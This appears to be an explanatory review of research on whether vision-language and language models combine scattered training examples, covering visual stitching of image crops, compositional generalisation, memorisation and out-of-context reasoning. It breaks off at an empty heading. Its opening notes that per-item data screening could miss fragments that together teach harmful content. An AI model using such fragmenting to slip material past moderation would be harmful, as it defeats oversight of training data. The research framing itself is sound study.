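# Can vision-language models combine training examples they never saw together?

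## What counts as combining examples, and what counts as memorising them?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that learns from images and text together. VLMs caption photographs, answer questions about charts and find pictures that match a phrase. They train on a very large number of separate items, usually an image paired with text, and each item covers only a little of its subject. One photograph may show a cathedral's door and another its tower. Many pictures show apples and many show melted things, but hardly any show a melted apple. It is an open question how far a VLM can combine such pieces to give a correct answer that no single item contained. The answer matters to developers because they cannot collect an example of every combination. They also screen training data for dangerous content one item at a time, which could miss items that look harmless separately but may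 together teach something harmful.

### How the models learn

VLMs come in two main types. A contrastive model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). The standard case is OpenAI's *CLIP*, which dates from 2021. It learned from images on the internet and the text beside them, and its training task was a matching exercise: given an image, pick the text that belongs to it out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the similarity s(i, j) is the dot product of image vector i with text vector j. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, write out the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Its core is the probability that the model gives to the right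 partner:

p(text i | image i) = exp(s(i, i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/T)

T is a "temperature" that makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. The loss averages −ln p over the batch, once for matching images to texts and once for matching texts to images. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) describes training geometrically, as pulling an image and its own caption together and pushing the image away from the other N − 1 captions. The trained model doesn't generate text, so to classify a photograph, a user supplies candidate captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the one whose vector best matches the image's.

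A generative VLM writes text. Training one from scratch is expensive (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), so developers often connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model with an adapter, a trained layer that maps image features into the language model's input space. Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and several of the experiments on combination use LLaVA or a model derived from it. In LLaVA, CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into feature vectors Z. A single matrix W converts them into vectors H = W·Z, which are the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives H together with the user's question, as if the picture were extra words.

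Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, keeping the image encoder and the language model fixed. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 instruction-and-answer samples, with the encoder still fixed. A training example in this second stage is one image, one or more questions about it, and the answers. The loss is computed only on the answers, which the model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from the image, the questions and the answer so far. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to this second stage and little to the architecture.

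The second stage is a case of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It works the same way as earlier training. The model processes an example, and the training program computes the loss and slightly adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers). Fine-tuning can change only the weights the developer leaves free, which in LLaVA are those of the adapter and the language model. Researchers like to study combination through fine-tuning because they can decide exactly what the new examples contain. They often cannot check what a commercial model was trained on. OpenAI, for instance, never published the data behind CLIP.

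Combination is puzzling because a generative VLM has no access to the picture or text of any other example while it processes one. Each example affects later processing only by changing the weights. Two examples can therefore combine only in the weights, or later, when the model answers a question using what it learned from both. Contrastive training is slightly different because the loss treats the other captions in the batch as wrong answers.

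### Four ways to scatter the parts

The parts of something can be separated in a dataset in several ways, and the experiments differ mainly in which one they use.

In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut pictures into crops and trained generative VLMs on each crop as a separate image. Each picture's crops shared an invented code. They then tested the models on the whole pictures, and they call the ability being tested visual stitching. Similarly, a person who had seen separate postcards of a church's door, clock and spire, all with the same address on the back, could probably match a photograph of the whole church to that address.

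Two concepts can each be common in a model's training data but never appear in the same image. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) charted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, and most of the chart was empty. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" and "tiny seat" occur rarely or never. Looking at words in general, Qu and Xie found pairs in the same collection that never share a caption, even though each word occurs more than 10,000 times.

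Knowledge can also be limited to one modality, either pictures or words. A child may have read about zebras in a book without illustrations and seen striped animals at the zoo, without anyone ever telling them that those animals were zebras. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the VLM version, in which the image encoder recognises zebras and the language model can write about them, but the data used to join the two contained no captioned pictures of zebras. To name the animal in a photograph, the VLM has to make a connection that training never made directly.

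Finally, a task may need skills that a model learned from separate tasks. For example, one dataset might train it to read printed text in photographs, and another to do sums given as text. Adding up a photographed restaurant bill requires both skills, but neither dataset contains an example of it.

### New combinations of known parts

Compositional generalisation means handling a new combination of parts that a model learned in other combinations. Uselis and colleagues make this exact with a grid. Take four colours and four shapes, which give sixteen combinations, and train on two combinations for each colour and each shape:

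| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | trained | trained | held out | held out |
| blue | held out | trained | trained | held out |
| green | held out | held out | trained | trained |
| yellow | trained | held out | held out | trained |

Every colour and every shape appears in training, but half the colour-shape pairs do not. Each trained pair appears in many images because position and rotation also vary. With 8 positions and 12 rotations, the eight trained pairs yield 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 images. The model has to name both the colour and the shape. If red squares were in training, a red square in a new position tests only ordinary generalisation. A red triangle tests compositional generalisation, because training included red shapes and triangles but no red triangles.

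On such a grid, a model can score well above chance on held-out combinations without combining anything. Uselis and colleagues average the accuracy over the two labels, colour and shape, so random guessing among four values gives 25%. Suppose a model matches the held-out red triangle to the most similar trained combination, say the red circle, and copies the circle's labels. It gets the colour right and the shape wrong, so it scores 50%.

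In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic: anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Knowing the grammar gives you both sentences, whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one. They made the same point about vision, expecting that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse. They concluded that neural networks, which have no such grammar built in, are the wrong model of the mind. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested for systematicity by training recurrent networks (an older design for processing sequences) to translate commands like "run twice" into actions. When the commands were split randomly between training and test, the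 best network got 99.8% of the new commands right. When training included "jump" only on its own, alongside full sets of commands for running and walking, the best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Under the same restriction, "turn left" reached 90.3%, probably because the turning action also occurs inside other commands, such as "walk left". The dispute continues. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence more favourable for large language models, and some evidence of compositionality in VLMs too. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a later network that Lake and Baroni had trained specifically for compositionality, and found that it struggled with rules even slightly unlike its training data.

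### Memorisation as a counterfactual

In ordinary speech, to memorise a text is to be able to recite it. That is a poor guide for trained models. A language model that has processed thousands of near-identical stock-market notices can complete the next one almost word for word, and it would do so just as well if any one of the thousands had been missing. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore use a counterfactual test, in which one trains with the example, trains again without it, and compares:

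memorisation of example i = P(right on i, if training included i) − P(right on i, if training left i out)

The probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an odd-looking photograph of a chair in 90% of the training runs that include it and 20% of the runs that don't. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.7. A plain photograph of a chair might be labelled correctly in 95% of runs with or without it, so it would score zero even when it was in the training data.

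Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the test to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, using the share of correctly predicted tokens in place of the label. In their news dataset, a press announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while a templated notice about share options, which had near-copies elsewhere in the data, scored 0.04. They compare this difference to psychologists' distinction between memory of particular events and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues have since adapted the test to the image-caption pairs used to train CLIP.

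The test is harder to apply when the same information is spread across several training examples. Suppose sixteen crops of one cat photograph carry the same code. Removing one crop may change nothing, because the other fifteen still link the cat to the code. Every crop may therefore score close to zero, even though the model's knowledge of the code comes entirely from the set. Removing all sixteen together is a more informative test. The whole photograph cannot be memorised in this sense, because it was never a training example and so cannot be removed. The crops' influence on it can still be measured. Feldman and Zhang calculate influence with the same subtraction, but they measure how much the presence of training example i changes accuracy on a different item, test item j.

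Their measurements suggest that memorising examples can help a network generalise, although they note that machine-learning courses usually teach the two as opposites. They trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and about 32% of the examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing those examples from training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4%, compared with about 2.6% for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,298 test images on which accuracy depended strongly on a single memorised training image, and in the pairs they looked at, the two images usually resembled each other. Their explanation is that photographs come in many rare subtypes. If the data contain only one picture of an unusual kind of chair, a network more or less has to memorise it to classify the next such chair correctly.

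A model can also use stored parts to respond correctly to a whole it never saw. It may store every crop of the cat with its code and then, given the whole cat, produce the right code because the picture resembles the crops. Zhou and colleagues think their models pass the whole-image test mostly in this way. The answer is correct and the whole picture was absent from training, but the model used only what it had stored. Whether this counts as combining examples depends on how the model got from the parts to the answer.

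### Look-up, linking and composition

A model can reach the right answer about a combination it never saw in training through at least three mechanisms. Each requires more of the model than the last.

The lowest step is look-up, where the model matches a new input to the stored part it most resembles. The whole cat contains an ear, and a crop of that ear came with the code "ar957", so the model writes "ar957". It doesn't have to combine information from different training examples. Copying the labels of the red circle is also look-up, but there it gives a half-wrong answer.

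Linking connects the parts to each other through a shared label. A crop that shows only grey fur could come from many things. If it carries the same code as a crop of a cat's face, training can tie the fur to the face through that code, and the model may then recognise the fur as part of a cat. A second test by Zhou and colleagues offers some evidence of linking. They give the model only the words "the cat", without the picture, and it must supply the code. No stored crop looks like a word, so visual matching alone is not enough. However, one crop with a clear view of the face could connect the code to the word "cat" without the other fifteen, so success in this test does not prove linking. Linking is also limited to things that share a label, so what a model learns about this cat and its code does not help it with a red triangle.

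Composition is the top step. Here the model builds a representation in which the parts have places of their own, so that it also covers wholes for which training offered no shared label. The simplest form is a linear factorisation, in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per part: v(red triangle) = v(red) + v(triangle). If a model's vectors have this form, the trained cells of the grid settle the held-out ones by arithmetic:

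v(red triangle) = v(red circle) − v(blue circle) + v(blue triangle)

All three terms on the right belong to trained cells, and similar sums reach the other seven held-out cells.

Gideoni and colleagues use machine translation to illustrate the difference between the bottom and the top of the ladder. A linear map from English word vectors to Spanish ones can translate words outside its training pairs, which a dictionary of those pairs could not do, because the word vectors of the two languages are arranged in partly the same way. An adapter between pictures and words may likewise capture structure common to both and put the zebra in the right place without an entry for it, or it may be only a look-up table, with no entry for the zebra. The two kinds of adapter can give identical answers on everything in the training data, so an experiment is evidence of linking only where look-up would have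 failed, and evidence of composition only where linking would have failed as well.

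## Can a model learn a whole picture from fragments seen separately?

Zhou and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question, which they posted in June 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year. They fine-tuned models on crops of photographs labelled with invented codes. The models did well at giving the code for a whole photograph, but much worse when they were given only the name of what it shows. It is less clear how the models did this, because a model could pass both tests without combining the crops into a whole picture.

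### The experiment

The experiment used three sets of 20 photographs, one each of food, animals and landmarks. The food and animal photographs came from two standard research collections, Food101 and ImageNet, and the landmark photographs from the stock-photo site Pexels. Zhou and colleagues expected the sets to differ in difficulty. Landmarks have a lot of fine detail, so even a small piece of one can be distinctive, while a small piece of a dish or an animal may show little more than texture. Each photograph got its own invented code, so a model could only have learned which code belonged to which photograph during fine-tuning.

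They cut each photograph along a 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 grid, giving 4, 16 or 64 crops. Each training item contains only one crop, with a short text that links it to the code. On the finest grid, a set of 20 photographs becomes 1,280 items. For comparison, they also trained models on the uncut photographs. They trained five times for each way of cutting, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random parts of training).

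In the image-based stitching test, the model gets the whole photograph and has to supply the code. In the reference-based stitching test, it gets only words, such as "donuts" or the name of a mausoleum. The reference-based test resembles inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a language model infers an unstated fact from evidence spread over many training texts.

### Mean rank

The evaluation does not wait for the model to write a code. It computes the probability that the model gives to each of the 20 codes in the set, and sorts the codes from most to least probable. The rank of the correct code is the number of codes above it. If the photograph shows donuts and the model gives two other codes a higher probability than the donuts' own, the rank is 2. The mean rank is the average over all 20 photographs, so a perfect model scores 0. Random guessing gives

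(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) / 20 = 9.5

Zhou and colleagues take the measure from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025), a study of how language models use newly learned facts. The measure is useful because it detects partial learning. If the correct code moves from tenth place to third, the model has learned something from fine-tuning, even though it would still write a different code.

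A model that ignores the photographs and always sorts the codes in the same order scores exactly 9.5, because each code is correct for exactly one photograph. A model that sorts them at random for each photograph also scores 9.5 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1.3 between runs. A single run at 8 could therefore easily be luck, but an average of 8 over five independent runs would be harder to explain that way.

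The mean rank also does not measure how many answers were right. A model that ranks the correct code first for 17 photographs and last for the other three scores 2.85. A model that ranks the correct code fourth every time scores nearly the same, 3, without ever giving a right answer.

Zhou and colleagues used the same measure to check whether the models recognised the uncut photographs, ranking names instead of codes. All four models in this check scored 0 on the animals. On food, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.05, meaning it put the right name first for 19 dishes and second for the other. Landmarks were harder, with scores from 0.40 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 1.65 for InternVL3-8B. A model that does not reliably know a building's name can hardly connect that name to a code, so weak reference-based results on landmarks may partly reflect weak recognition.

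### What the models learned

The experiments cover about 20 models with 1 to 90 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). The models come from seven families: Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, InternVL3, and two generations of LLaVA.

On whole photographs, the mean rank stayed below 3 even in the worst case, so a model that had processed a picture only as 64 separate crops could still place the picture's code near the top of the list. Results were much weaker with names. Models beat chance when the crops were large, but at 64 crops per photograph most had a mean rank close to 9.5. Gideoni and colleagues found that no linear map aligns the vectors of vision models with those of language models, so some gap between the two tests is to be expected.

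Part of the decline with smaller crops may be dilution. Suppose only the face is recognisable in a photograph of a cat, and it fits inside one crop. With 4 crops, a quarter of the examples that carry the code show the cat clearly. With 64 crops, at most one in 64 does, and the rest link the code to fur, grass and sky. The face may also be split across several crops, none of them recognisable. The word "cat" is then only weakly connected to the code. The whole photograph does not have this problem, because it also contains the fur, grass and sky.

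Qwen2-VL did best among the families, and mid-sized models usually did better than both smaller and larger ones. The models' designs might explain this. Qwen2-VL, for example, accepts images of different sizes and produces more or fewer feature vectors accordingly, while InternVL3 divides images into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. The training settings might also explain it. The learning rate, a number that scales each adjustment of the weights, usually has a different best value for each model. Zhou and colleagues show a comparison of learning rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, and they used the best of those rates for every model. That choice could have contributed to both results by favouring Qwen2-VL over other families and mid-sized models over larger and smaller ones. A fair comparison would require tuning the rate for each model.

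### Could look-up explain the results?

A model can pass the image-based test by look-up alone, and a single clear crop of the cat's face might be enough to pass the reference-based test. Zhou and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the other crops contribute anything.

One experiment tracked ambiguous crops, such as a piece of plain fur, from which the models could not at first tell what the photograph showed. During fine-tuning, the models became better at identifying what these crops belonged to, although the training text gave only codes. Neither the fur nor the code shows whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so the models most likely learned this from other crops with the same code.

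However, a model that trains on hundreds of small crops may simply get better at recognising small crops in general. Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, because a model tends to do better the next time on crops selected for its poor performance, even if it has changed only at random. Shuffling the codes, so that crops of the same photograph no longer share one, would test both explanations. If ambiguous crops became just as identifiable after this training, the shared code would not be the cause.

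Other researchers treat a similar ability as a form of memorisation. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) examines image encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which mostly uses pictures without labels. The test crops a training picture to a piece of background that does not show the main object, finds the labelled pictures whose vectors are closest to the crop's, and uses their labels to predict the object. If the prediction is correct, the encoder may have stored what else was in that particular picture, or it may have relied on a general association, such as grass with sheep. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with a model that did not train on the picture, as in Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual test.

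In the crop experiment, the model before fine-tuning serves as a comparison of this kind. It could not identify the fur until it was fine-tuned. By the standard of the déjà vu test, the fine-tuned model has therefore memorised which animal in one photograph this piece of fur belongs to. This is compatible with linking, because the model joined two training examples to learn it. But the fact concerns a single photograph and may not help with another picture of a cat. Testing the model on new photographs of the same animals would show how far the knowledge extends.

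For the other control, Zhou and colleagues removed the clear crops and trained models on the ambiguous ones alone. The results got worse but stayed better than chance. This is weak evidence on the image-based test, because the whole photograph also contains the ambiguous crops, and a model can match one of them to the photograph as easily as it can a clear crop. The control is stronger evidence on the reference-based test, because it removes the single crop that could have connected the code to the name.

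How much force this has depends on how ambiguous the crops are. A crop may be too unclear for a model to name and still shift the odds. Suppose a piece of fur makes "cat" one and a half times as likely as "dog". One such crop is weak evidence, but sixteen of them, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect. Each crop would slightly strengthen the connection between the code and cats, and these small changes would accumulate in the weights until they affected the model's answers.

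This would be a real combination of training examples rather than look-up, since no single example would have been enough. However, the model would be combining weak hints about the object's category, which it could do without any information about how the pieces fit together. Sixteen pieces of fur from sixteen different cats might work equally well if they shared a code.

### Linking without a picture

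A chain of associations through the shared code could join separate training examples without the model forming a picture of a whole cat. This could produce much the same behaviour as assembling the crops in the model's weights, which is what the word "stitching" suggests. To identify the fur, the model would go from the crop to the code and then from the code to the name. It can connect the code with the name because it already knew before fine-tuning that the kind of face shown in another crop belongs to a cat.

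It is doubtful whether a model can follow such a chain in one go. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, answered two-hop questions such as "Where was Ann's boss born?", which require one fact about Ann and another about the boss. Training presented every fact in a one-hop question. When the models had to answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps, they could use a fact as a step in a two-hop question only if training had also included it in that position in such a question. Writing out the steps let them cope with some kinds of facts missing from the two-hop training questions, but never when the first entity in the question was missing from them too.

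The chain from fur to "cat" is also difficult because the code came last in the training texts. The models practised going from a crop to a code, but going from a code to a name is the reverse direction, and language models often fail to reverse what they have learned.

In a more encouraging case, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned language models on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. The models correctly answered "Japanese", combining the new fact with one from their original training. Feng and colleagues propose that the original training creates "extractive structures", sets of network components that work together to make such inferences possible. Crops and codes involve a similar combination, because the link between the face and the code is new but the model already connects the face with the word "cat".

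A model might also name the fur without a chain, that is, without first retrieving the code. Learning to write "ar957" after both the face and the fur could make the model's internal vectors for the two crops more similar, at least in the respects that matter for choosing the code. Whatever the model could already write about the face would then become more likely for the fur too.

Evidence from text shows how a label can spread in roughly this way. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used facts that language models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned models on sentences that paired some of the places with their continent's animal. The sentences presented these pairings as details from a novel and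 never explained that the animals stood for continents. The models were then tested on places left out of the fine-tuning. For example, a model that had learned "crab" for Paris had to choose the animal for Munich.

Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations and eleven models, and the results varied a lot between relations. The best predictor of how far the labels spread was how easily the original property could be read from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. They measured this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those vectors. Within each model, the probe's accuracy and the later spread of the labels correlated at 0.87 to 0.92. A model's ability to state the original fact was a poorer predictor. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for that ability, the number of answers and training subjects, and how common the subjects are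 in pretraining text.

If pictures work the same way, a model that learns a code from the cat's face should also apply it to anything from which it can easily read the property "cat". That would include other photographs of cats and, if the vectors for pictures and words have enough in common, the word "cat". It would also explain the gap between recognition and reference-based stitching. The models named the whole animals perfectly, but with 64 crops most could not connect the animals' names to the codes. Apparently, a model can state a fact without being able to build on it. However, Mehri and Schütze studied only text, so the extension to crops remains a hypothesis.

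Under this explanation, a model passes the reference-based test partly by overgeneralising. The code belongs to one photograph of one dog, but the test uses only the word "dog", so the model has to attach the code to the whole category to score well. The landmark set avoids this problem because each name stands for one building. Because there is only one photograph per animal, the experiment cannot show whether a model treats the code as the name of the picture, the animal or the species.

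### Why would stating the positions hurt?

Zhou and colleagues changed the training text to describe each crop as a partial image and state its row and column in the grid, but the models did worse with this information. The harm was greatest with 4 and 16 crops. With 64 crops, the results were already so close to random that the change made little difference.

This counts against the jigsaw explanation. A model that used the positions to arrange the crops should have done better with them, or at least no worse. The result fits better with a model that learns associations between pieces and codes without using a layout.

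The comparison has a weakness, however, because the training text states a row and column, while a question about the whole photograph or its name has none to state. The models may have learned to give the code only when the text looks like the training text. They may also have linked the code to the combination of a crop and its stated position, so that part of the cue would be missing at the test. The positions cannot have served as a shortcut on their own, because every position in the grid occurs once with every code. Still, a mismatch between training and test could hurt a model whether or not it assembles pictures. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text, such as a random number for each crop, would help to separate the effect of the mismatch from a failure to assemble pictures.

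Pictures made of the same pieces in different arrangements would give a more direct test. Suppose one picture has a red tile on the left and a blue tile on the right, another has them the other way round, and each picture has its own code. The training text states the position of each tile. Knowing which tiles a picture contains would not be enough to identify its code, so a model would have to relate the stated positions to the layout of the whole picture. With the photographs of food, animals and landmarks, a model only needs to know roughly which pieces go with which code.

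### Unequal amounts of training

Models trained on four crops per photograph did better than models trained on the uncut photograph. This is odd, because the uncut photograph contains everything in the crops and also shows how they fit together. The gain matters mainly for the reference-based test. On the image-based test, models trained on uncut photographs are tested on their own training examples, so other models have little room to do better.

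Zhou and colleagues suggest that cutting up an image acts as data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of an image, such as shifted or cropped ones. Different views of the same object make it harder for a model to rely on an accidental detail of one picture. The model might therefore learn more about donuts from four partial views of them than from one full view repeated many times.

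But the models did not all get the same amount of training. They processed the uncut photographs 15 times and the crops five times. Counting one exposure each time a model processes a training item, the totals for a set of 20 photographs are:

| Pieces per photograph | Training items | Passes | Total exposures | Exposures per code | Times each part of the photograph appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
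| 1 (uncut) | 20 | 15 | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 400 | 20 | 5 |
| 16 | 320 | 5 | 1,600 | 80 | 5 |
| 64 | 1,280 | 5 | 6,400 | 320 | 5 |

With four crops, the models practised each code 20 times instead of 15. If a quarter of the photograph is usually enough to recognise donuts, they also had more chances to connect the code with donuts. Both the variety of views and the amount of practice changed, so either could explain the better results.

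However, according to Zhou and colleagues, results typically level off in fewer than five passes, and the uncut photographs had 15. If those runs had stopped improving, five more exposures per code should not matter much, and augmentation would be the more plausible explanation. Two further runs could show which explanation is right. Training on the uncut photographs for 20 passes would give 400 exposures, the same as with four crops. A second run of 20 passes, using slightly shifted or resized versions of the uncut photographs, would show what augmentation does without cropping.

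The unequal training makes the main result more convincing for the smaller crops. Models trained on 64 crops per photograph had about 21 times as many exposures as models trained on the uncut photographs, yet most of them still did little better than chance on names. Their training included the codes many times but probably lacked examples that connected a code with something recognisable.

Success on the reference-based test also depended on the learning rate. At rates of 1e-6 and 5e-6 (0.000001 and 0.000005), Qwen2-VL-7B failed completely, even after training on the uncut photographs. At 1e-5 it succeeded, and Zhou and colleagues chose that rate because it was the most stable and gave the best results. They point out that Feng and colleagues also found that generalisation from new facts depends on the learning rate.

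Linking a picture to a word may require larger changes to the weights than a low learning rate produces, or the low-rate runs may have been too short. In batches of eight, 300 exposures amount to about 38 updates, compared with 800 for the 64-crop condition. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates would let the weights move roughly as far as before. The comparison of learning rates used uncut photographs, which had the fewest updates, so it cannot show whether 5e-6 is always too low or just needed more updates. It does show that a negative result at one learning rate is weak evidence that a model cannot stitch.

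### How far the results reach

The experiment is small, with 60 photographs in total and at most 20 codes for a model to choose among. In a set of 20 animals of different kinds, a rough idea of colour and texture may be enough to exclude most of the candidates. Choosing among thousands of codes, or among the codes for 20 photographs of similar brown dogs, would require the model to have learned more about each picture.

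Zhou and colleagues also describe both forms of stitching as highly unstable, especially with small crops. Scores fluctuate considerably during training, so a model's score can depend on when training stops. The average results for Qwen2-VL-7B were still consistent across the five random seeds, so its stitching is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

A better rank also does not mean that the model gives the right answer. If the correct code ranks third, two wrong codes have a higher probability, and someone who asks the model for the code will probably get a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that at any rank above 0, stitching does not show up directly in the model's text. The mean rank detects knowledge that a user would rarely notice. The reference-based results are therefore better evidence that some information passes from the crops to the names than that a model can learn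 a usable fact this way.

All the models had weights that anyone can download, and the newest came out in 2025. Zhou and colleagues included several large models, with up to 90 billion parameters, but no proprietary VLMs, which they suggest testing next. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published replication on newer open models or on proprietary ones. Newer models may recognise smaller pieces of a picture, which would make some of the ambiguous crops clear. A better score could then simply reflect better recognition, so researchers would have to sort the crops into clear and ambiguous again for each model before comparing it with the old results.

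## Do language models infer unstated facts from scattered documents in the same way?

Zhou and colleagues described visual stitching as the visual version of inductive out-of-context reasoning, which researchers had already found in language models. The text experiments are in one respect better evidence of combination than the image-crop experiments, because researchers could make sure that no single document was enough to infer the unstated fact.

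*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the broader ability as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window, the text available to the model as it answers. The model may chain facts it already knows, such as Taylor Swift's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in literature. In the inductive form, it infers what underlies many separate observations. Evans assumes that chaining happens while the model computes its answer, but part of the inductive inference may happen during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

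### Five tasks with a hidden value

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced the inductive form and defined it formally. Each task has a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city. One function, φ_T, generates the training documents from z, and another, φ_E, generates the test questions:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The questions differ in form from the documents, and the prompt contains no documents, so a model can do well on Q only if it learned z in training. The five tasks were these:

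| Task | Hidden value | A training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | "City 50337" is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of the coin: heads | How likely is heads? |
| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of functions | The pair x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs and outputs from one of the pair, with no name | Which functions were in use? |
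| Parity learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X2 + X3 + X1 is odd | What is X2? |

In every task, one document is not enough to determine the hidden value. For example, a function that outputs 6 for 19 could be dividing by three or subtracting 13. The coins need the most evidence. A single head is only 8/7 times as likely from a coin with an 80% chance of heads as from one with a 70% chance, and telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

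Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on all except the functions task. When asked about the coins, every model preferred the answer 80%, including those trained on 70% coins. But the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and this difference was enough to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models were trained on. The flips had clearly affected the weights, but a user who asked for the answer would often have got a wrong one.

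### The city task

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each identified by a random five-digit number. The documents compared each one with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a model could not solve the task from a close neighbour. Each known city had one question about distance and one about compass direction, both in five wordings, which makes 500 × 2 × 5 = 5,000 documents. Comparisons among the hidden cities added 45 more, for a total of 5,045 documents per hidden city, or 25,225 in all.

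Distances alone would be enough to locate a city. Suppose one document says that City 50337 is 6,000 km from Toronto. The city could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around Toronto. If a second document says it is 6,600 km from Delhi, it must also lie on a circle around Delhi. The two circles cross at only two points, Paris and a spot in the Arctic Ocean north of eastern Siberia. The distance to Nairobi would show which is correct, because Nairobi is about 6,500 km from Paris and about 10,700 km from the Arctic spot.

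In the real documents, Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km, so that a model could not match the figures to distances it had already memorised. Each circle therefore becomes a band, and three bands overlap in a patch a few hundred kilometres wide. If the errors are independent, 500 distances would narrow the patch to roughly ten kilometres.

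Ten GPT-3.5 models, each trained with different numbers and wordings, predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city the number stood for. They put a 57% probability on the correct local food in a five-way choice where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The food question needs both forms of out-of-context reasoning, since the model must infer the city and then connect it with a country and its cooking.

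The set-up made the task easier in two ways. Every document began with an instruction stating that a company encodes cities around the world with unique numbers, so the models did not have to discover that "City 50337" was a real place. Treutlein and colleagues also chose the hidden cities because they were famous. In other runs the hidden city was Ankara, and GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet the models could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The error therefore probably came from a strong prior preference for the famous city, and the 56% might be much lower for ordinary towns.

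### Combining in training or when answering?

A fine-tuned model might store the documents separately and combine them only when someone asks a question. To see how plausible this is, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning it, and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o, a later model, did better on the cities task, but not as well as fine-tuning.

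If a model cannot combine 200 distances given in its prompt, it probably cannot recall them from its weights and combine them in a single step. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models most likely learned the hidden values during training.

This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is the better way to learn from such documents. The fine-tuned models had thousands of documents per city, although increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 helped little. Treutlein and colleagues also chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and did not try to optimise the prompts. Above all, a model allowed to write out its reasoning could do the geometry step by step.

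### Where the inference failed

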